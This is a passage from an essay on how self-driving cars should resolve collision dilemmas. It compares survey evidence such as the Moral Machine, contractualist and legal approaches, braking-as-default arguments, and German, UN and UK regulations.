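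They suggest that a community that wants traffic policy to save as many lives as possible could require cars to put pedestrians first in most circumstances, because pedestrians are the weaker party. They argue that this would not favour one part of society over another, since anybody can walk one day and ride the next. Many people do both, but those who never ride would gain more than those who ride everywhere.

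A community's ends may also be unjust to some of its members. If a town ranked fast journeys far above the safety of its few cyclists, sending cars close to C might serve its ends well. Rodríguez-Alcázar and colleagues similarly accept that a community deciding about guns may rank individual freedom much higher than security. They add that anyone can still judge a political decision morally. So C could call the rule unjust, but the legislators could reply that answering this complaint was not their job. Brändle and Schmidt suspect that the approach can't properly distinguish legitimate from illegitimate authority, and C's case suggests they are right.

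### What surveys can contribute

All these proposals require some knowledge of what people think. The largest attempt to find out was the Moral Machine, which researchers at MIT put online in 2016. *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences* explains that each visitor saw 13 dilemmas in which a self-driving car would certainly kill one of two people or groups, and chose which. The dilemmas varied nine factors, including the number of victims, their age and whether they were crossing legally. By 2018, Edmond Awad and colleagues had collected almost 40 million decisions from 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories.

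The table shows how much each factor affected people's choices. The figure of 0.51, for instance, means that people were 51 percentage points more likely to spare a larger group than a smaller one.

| Preferred | Over | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| People | Pets | 0.58 |
| More lives | Fewer lives | 0.51 |
| Younger people | Older people | 0.49 |
| People obeying the law | People breaking it | 0.35 |
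| Higher social status | Lower social status | 0.35 |
| Fitter people | Less fit people | 0.16 |
| Women | Men | 0.12 |
| Pedestrians | Passengers | 0.10 |
| Staying on course | Swerving | 0.06 |

The answers also varied between regions. People in a group of mostly East Asian countries gave much less weight to youth than people elsewhere did, and people in more unequal countries tended to favour those of high status more strongly.

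These results probably overstate how much people want cars to discriminate, because the Moral Machine made them choose a victim. Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray ran smaller studies in which participants could also say that the car should treat both sides equally. When the choice was only between children and elderly people, 96.1 per cent wanted to save the children. With the third option, 77.3 per cent preferred equal treatment. Only that option didn't mention killing, so some participants may have thought that nobody would die. Bigman and Gray corrected the wording in a second study, and 61.1 per cent still chose equal treatment of young and old.

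Published accounts of the second study disagree about whether most participants wanted to save the greater number of lives. According to *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences*, 81.6 per cent wanted to save more lives and 17.9 per cent wanted equal treatment. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, reads the study's supplementary data the other way round, with 81.6 per cent for equal treatment. Hölzer's reading fits better with the statement in *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences* that obedience to the law was the only factor for which participants did not prefer equality. If Hölzer is right, the public's wish to save the greater number, which many writers treat as settled, may depend heavily on how researchers ask about it.

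It is also unclear what participants meant by equality. They might have wanted the car to ignore personal features and stay on course, or to choose at random. Awad and colleagues replied to Bigman and Gray that participants in the Moral Machine could adjust their preferences afterwards with a slider, and that the strongest preferences remained. But people may not like to contradict choices they have just made.

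John Harris, who devised the survival lottery, rejects using people's preferences to answer moral questions. He compares it to finding out whether the world is flat by asking people whether they would prefer it to be. *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences* replies that moral philosophers don't seem to have more reliable intuitions than anyone else. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found no evidence that expertise makes philosophers less swayed by the order or wording of cases. This is a good reason not to defer to philosophers' intuitions, but it doesn't make untrained intuitions any more reliable. Philosophers can still offer arguments, which other people can check.

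Surveys are more useful when they aren't treated as votes. Brändle and Schmidt would use the answers as evidence of what citizens share and test them against the principles behind existing law. This would immediately rule out the preference for people of high status, because it conflicts with a commitment to equality that most citizens hold more firmly. Rodríguez-Alcázar and colleagues suggest consensus conferences, in which citizens discuss a policy with experts and consider the public good and their community's values rather than their own. These would involve far fewer people than the Moral Machine, but participants would have to give reasons and listen to objections.

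### Public opinion, moral theory and human rights

In their 2025 book *Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair propose a way to combine public opinion with moral theory. They start from a method that Julian Savulescu and colleagues developed for controversial new technologies. As Hölzer explains it, the case for a policy is stronger the better it fits public preferences and serious moral theories. Researchers first have to screen the preferences for bias, for instance by offering an equality option. Where the result is unclear, Paulo and Kirchmair use human rights to decide.

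For example, people disagree about whether self-driving cars should consider age when choosing whom to save. The Moral Machine found a strong preference for saving the young, but most of Bigman and Gray's participants chose equal treatment. Kantians reject any distinction based on personal features, while utilitarians may favour people with more years to live. Human rights law forbids discrimination, including by age in most jurisdictions. Paulo and Kirchmair conclude that cars should ignore age.

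Hölzer finds the proposal attractive but incomplete. In ordinary reflective equilibrium, people revise their principles and judgements in light of each other. Here, theory and opinion seem to be scores that are added together, and Paulo and Kirchmair say little about how to balance them. Human rights may not be an independent third element either, because the moral reasons for equal treatment already appear in the theories. Human rights can also rule out one policy without selecting among the rest. In the running case, a rule that chose BARRIER and a rule that chose BRAKE could both ignore everyone's age, sex and race. P and the two pedestrians also have the same right to life, so human rights would not decide between the two rules.

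### Braking as the default

Hölzer would settle such cases by having the car brake. The argument is mainly about uncertainty. A car's sensors may miss people who are partly hidden, other road users may react unpredictably to a swerve, and a car that leaves the road may roll over or hit something it failed to detect. Engineers can justify a swerve only if the car can reliably estimate these extra risks. Until it can, Hölzer thinks braking must be the default. (Hölzer works on the ethics of automated driving at Mercedes-Benz but wrote the article as a doctoral candidate.)

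United Nations Regulation No. 157 already comes close to this. It covers automated lane-keeping systems, which still need a human ready to take over. Such a system may swerve to avoid a collision only if the swerve is at least as safe for the occupants and other road users as braking, does not cause a collision with anyone in the car's predicted path, and does not force a vehicle in the next lane to brake unmanageably hard.

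If the regulation applied to the running case, the second condition would count heavily against CYCLE LANE, because the swerve would probably hit C. BARRIER is harder to judge because it lowers the total risk but puts all of it on P. The car may steer into the barrier if "at least as safe" refers to everyone taken together, but not if the swerve has to be as safe for each person. The wording does not settle this disagreement, which also divides utilitarians from contractualists.

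Hölzer also argues that dilemmas on the road would mostly result from someone breaking the law, and that it seems wrong to resolve them by weighing the lives of law-abiding people against the lives of those who caused the danger. This argument supports BRAKE when A and B have ignored a signal, but gives no reason to prefer BRAKE when the signal was faulty.

Uncertainty justifies a default better than it justifies a rule without exceptions. In the running case, BARRIER has the lowest expected number of deaths even after counting the dangers of swerving. Lawlor (2022), in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, asks how someone who would divert the trolley can justify programming cars not to swerve in an apparently similar case. Uncertainty about the outcome is a good answer as long as it is real. If better sensors removed most of it, a defender of braking would need another reason, such as C's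 right not to have danger redirected towards them. Hölzer says the default fits Paulo and Kirchmair's own list of rules, but that list includes saving the greatest number, which braking would not do with twenty pedestrians in the road.

### Traffic law as a contract already in force

Engineers could also look for agreement in the law that drivers already follow. J. Christian Gerdes, an engineer at Stanford, worked on this idea with collaborators at Ford, which has a policy of always following the law. According to Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars*, they began by asking whether that policy covers automated driving and when, if ever, a car may ethically break a traffic law.

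*Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles* (D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues, 2022) treats the traffic code, court decisions and general legal principles as a social contract for driving, which legislators and judges have refined over time to balance safety against mobility. The central principle of this contract is the duty of care, which requires each road user to take reasonable care not to injure others. The paper derives three rules, in order of priority: the car must maintain its duty of care to all road users, actively avoid harm, and follow the traffic code.

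This order explains why a car may cross a solid line into an empty lane to avoid a child. Avoiding harm ranks above the traffic code, and because the lane is empty, the car breaches no duty to anyone there. Courts already allow something similar through the defence of necessity, which excuses breaking a law to prevent a greater harm. In *People v. Morris*, an American case about reckless driving on the way to a hospital, the judge wrote that nobody need bleed to death to obey the Vehicle Code.

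If a cyclist is in the other lane, the car can't swerve into it, because the duty of care ranks above avoiding harm. The rules therefore exclude CYCLE LANE in the running case, whatever the barrier would do to P. If the car was travelling at a reasonable speed and A and B stepped out too late for it to stop, it meets its duty to them by braking hard. Steering into the barrier would probably breach its duty to P, if passengers are owed the same care as everyone else. The car would then brake even for twenty pedestrians, because the duties aren't added together. A utilitarian would object to that result, as they would to Scanlon's.

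The proposal has advantages because people already know most of the rules, and legislators can change them by a process that citizens recognise. D'Amato and colleagues point out that if cars comply strictly, a change in the traffic code will directly change how they drive, which is rarely true of human drivers. This partly meets Himmelreich's concern about authority. The proposal also avoids Dworkin's complaint about hypothetical contracts, because the law actually exists.

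But calling the law a contract doesn't show that everybody has agreed to it. C may think that the traffic code gives motorists too much priority, and a contractualist would want to test the code before relying on it. The law also developed around human drivers, who have a fraction of a second to react. Reasonable care may require more of engineers, who have months to decide what the car should do. D'Amato and colleagues hold programming decisions to the same standard of reasonableness as human actions and conclude that engineers need no new laws or "endless philosophical debate". Yet they recognise that engineers must turn the code's "reasonable and prudent" following distance into a number. People may well continue to debate what that number should be.

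Brändle and Schmidt would use the law more modestly. They think identifying the principles behind traffic law is a promising way to find out what citizens share. The law would supply material for the first step of their method, and citizens could still revise that material in the third.

### What governments have agreed on

Official codes and laws are a practical test of how much people can agree on. In 2017, the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving, appointed by the German transport minister, published a code of twenty rules. The code forbids distinctions based on personal features such as age and sex. Programming cars to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable under the code, but it forbids offsetting victims against one another, and it forbids those who create the risks of traffic from sacrificing uninvolved people.

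A utilitarian can accept the statement about reducing injuries, and a follower of Foot can accept the protection for uninvolved people. They would still disagree about C, because the code doesn't make clear whether a cyclist in the next lane counts as involved. If C counts as involved, the code seems to allow a general policy of reducing injuries, even though that policy might sometimes send cars towards C.

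The code is only advice, but Germany's 2021 Act on Autonomous Driving has legal force. According to Hölzer, the Act requires a car's accident-avoidance system to avoid and reduce harm, to give human life the highest priority when different interests are at stake, and not to weigh lives by personal characteristics when harm to life is unavoidable. The first requirement seems to favour BARRIER in the running case. However, *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences* describes the regulation of dilemmas in Germany as still ambiguous.

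In 2020, a European Commission expert group published twenty recommendations that, according to Arfini and colleagues, cover road safety, privacy, fairness, explainability and responsibility. The recommendations are advisory, and they did not determine the weights in the planner that Geisslinger and colleagues built to follow them.

Britain has taken a different approach with its Automated Vehicles Act, which became law in May 2024 and requires the government to write a statement of safety principles. The principles must aim to make authorised cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and the roads safer than they would otherwise be. CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* reports that the government proposed ten draft principles and invited comments until 9 September 2026. Subject to the outcome of the consultation, the government plans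 to put the final version before Parliament in 2027, according to the insurance brokers' association BIBA (2026). The full regulatory framework should follow by late 2027, according to Beyond the Vote (2026).

The consultation document, *Automated vehicles* (2026), explains why the government didn't propose a higher standard. Nobody had defined one that regulators could measure, it would have gone beyond a draft international regulation, and it might have delayed cars that would save lives. In six public workshops, participants gave moderate support to "careful and competent", especially once they understood that it meant better than average. They often found the phrase ambiguous and mostly explained it by describing how such a driver behaves rather than by giving accident rates.

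That may be why the standard appeals to people with different moral theories. Most of them can picture a careful driver slowing down near a school without first agreeing on how many minutes of delay a child's safety is worth. But the standard gives little guidance on who should bear the remaining risk. Either of the two fleets that D and F might live with could pass a test of overall safety, even though F's risk is twice as high with the fleet that protects its occupants. Interaction with other road users is one of the five themes under which the government groups the behaviour it expects. Regulators could use that theme to require extra care around people like F, but they would still have to decide how much.

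### Whether agreement has to be vague

The official texts all aim to reduce harm, and German law explicitly puts human life above other interests. Most of the proposals also include traffic law and its duty of care. Beyond that, the clearest rules limit what a car may consider. A rule against weighing lives by personal characteristics is precise enough to program, and people can agree to it without ranking all their values. It conflicts, however, with the third-strongest preference in the Moral Machine experiment, which was for saving the young.

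These texts are vague about how much of one value to give up for another. None specifies how to weigh a passenger's risk against a pedestrian's, or one large risk against many small ones. In the first example, if one company's engineers treat a collision as four million times as bad as a second of delay, their car passes the cyclist at once, while a car from a company that chooses five million waits for more room. Both companies could say that their cars drive like a careful and competent person, and a regulator would find it hard to contradict either.

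People who disagree about weights can often agree on a word like "reasonable" because each expects it to mean roughly what they want. This works fairly well for human drivers, since courts can decide after a crash what was reasonable and accumulate examples. But a car's planning software needs a number in advance. If the law doesn't set one, the manufacturer will make the choice that citizens couldn't agree on, and Himmelreich thinks companies have no authority to make it alone.

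Vagueness doesn't guarantee agreement, either. When an earlier British government proposed the careful and competent standard, 56 per cent of respondents supported it and 39 per cent opposed it. Rules can also be more precise. Regulation 157 sets fairly specific conditions for a swerve, though its wording leaves the case of the barrier unclear. Regulators could treat other trade-offs similarly, by setting a minimum weight for a collision and requiring companies to publish the figures they use above it. Some citizens would think any minimum too low and others too high, but a legislature could change the number, and C could object to it before a car acted on it.
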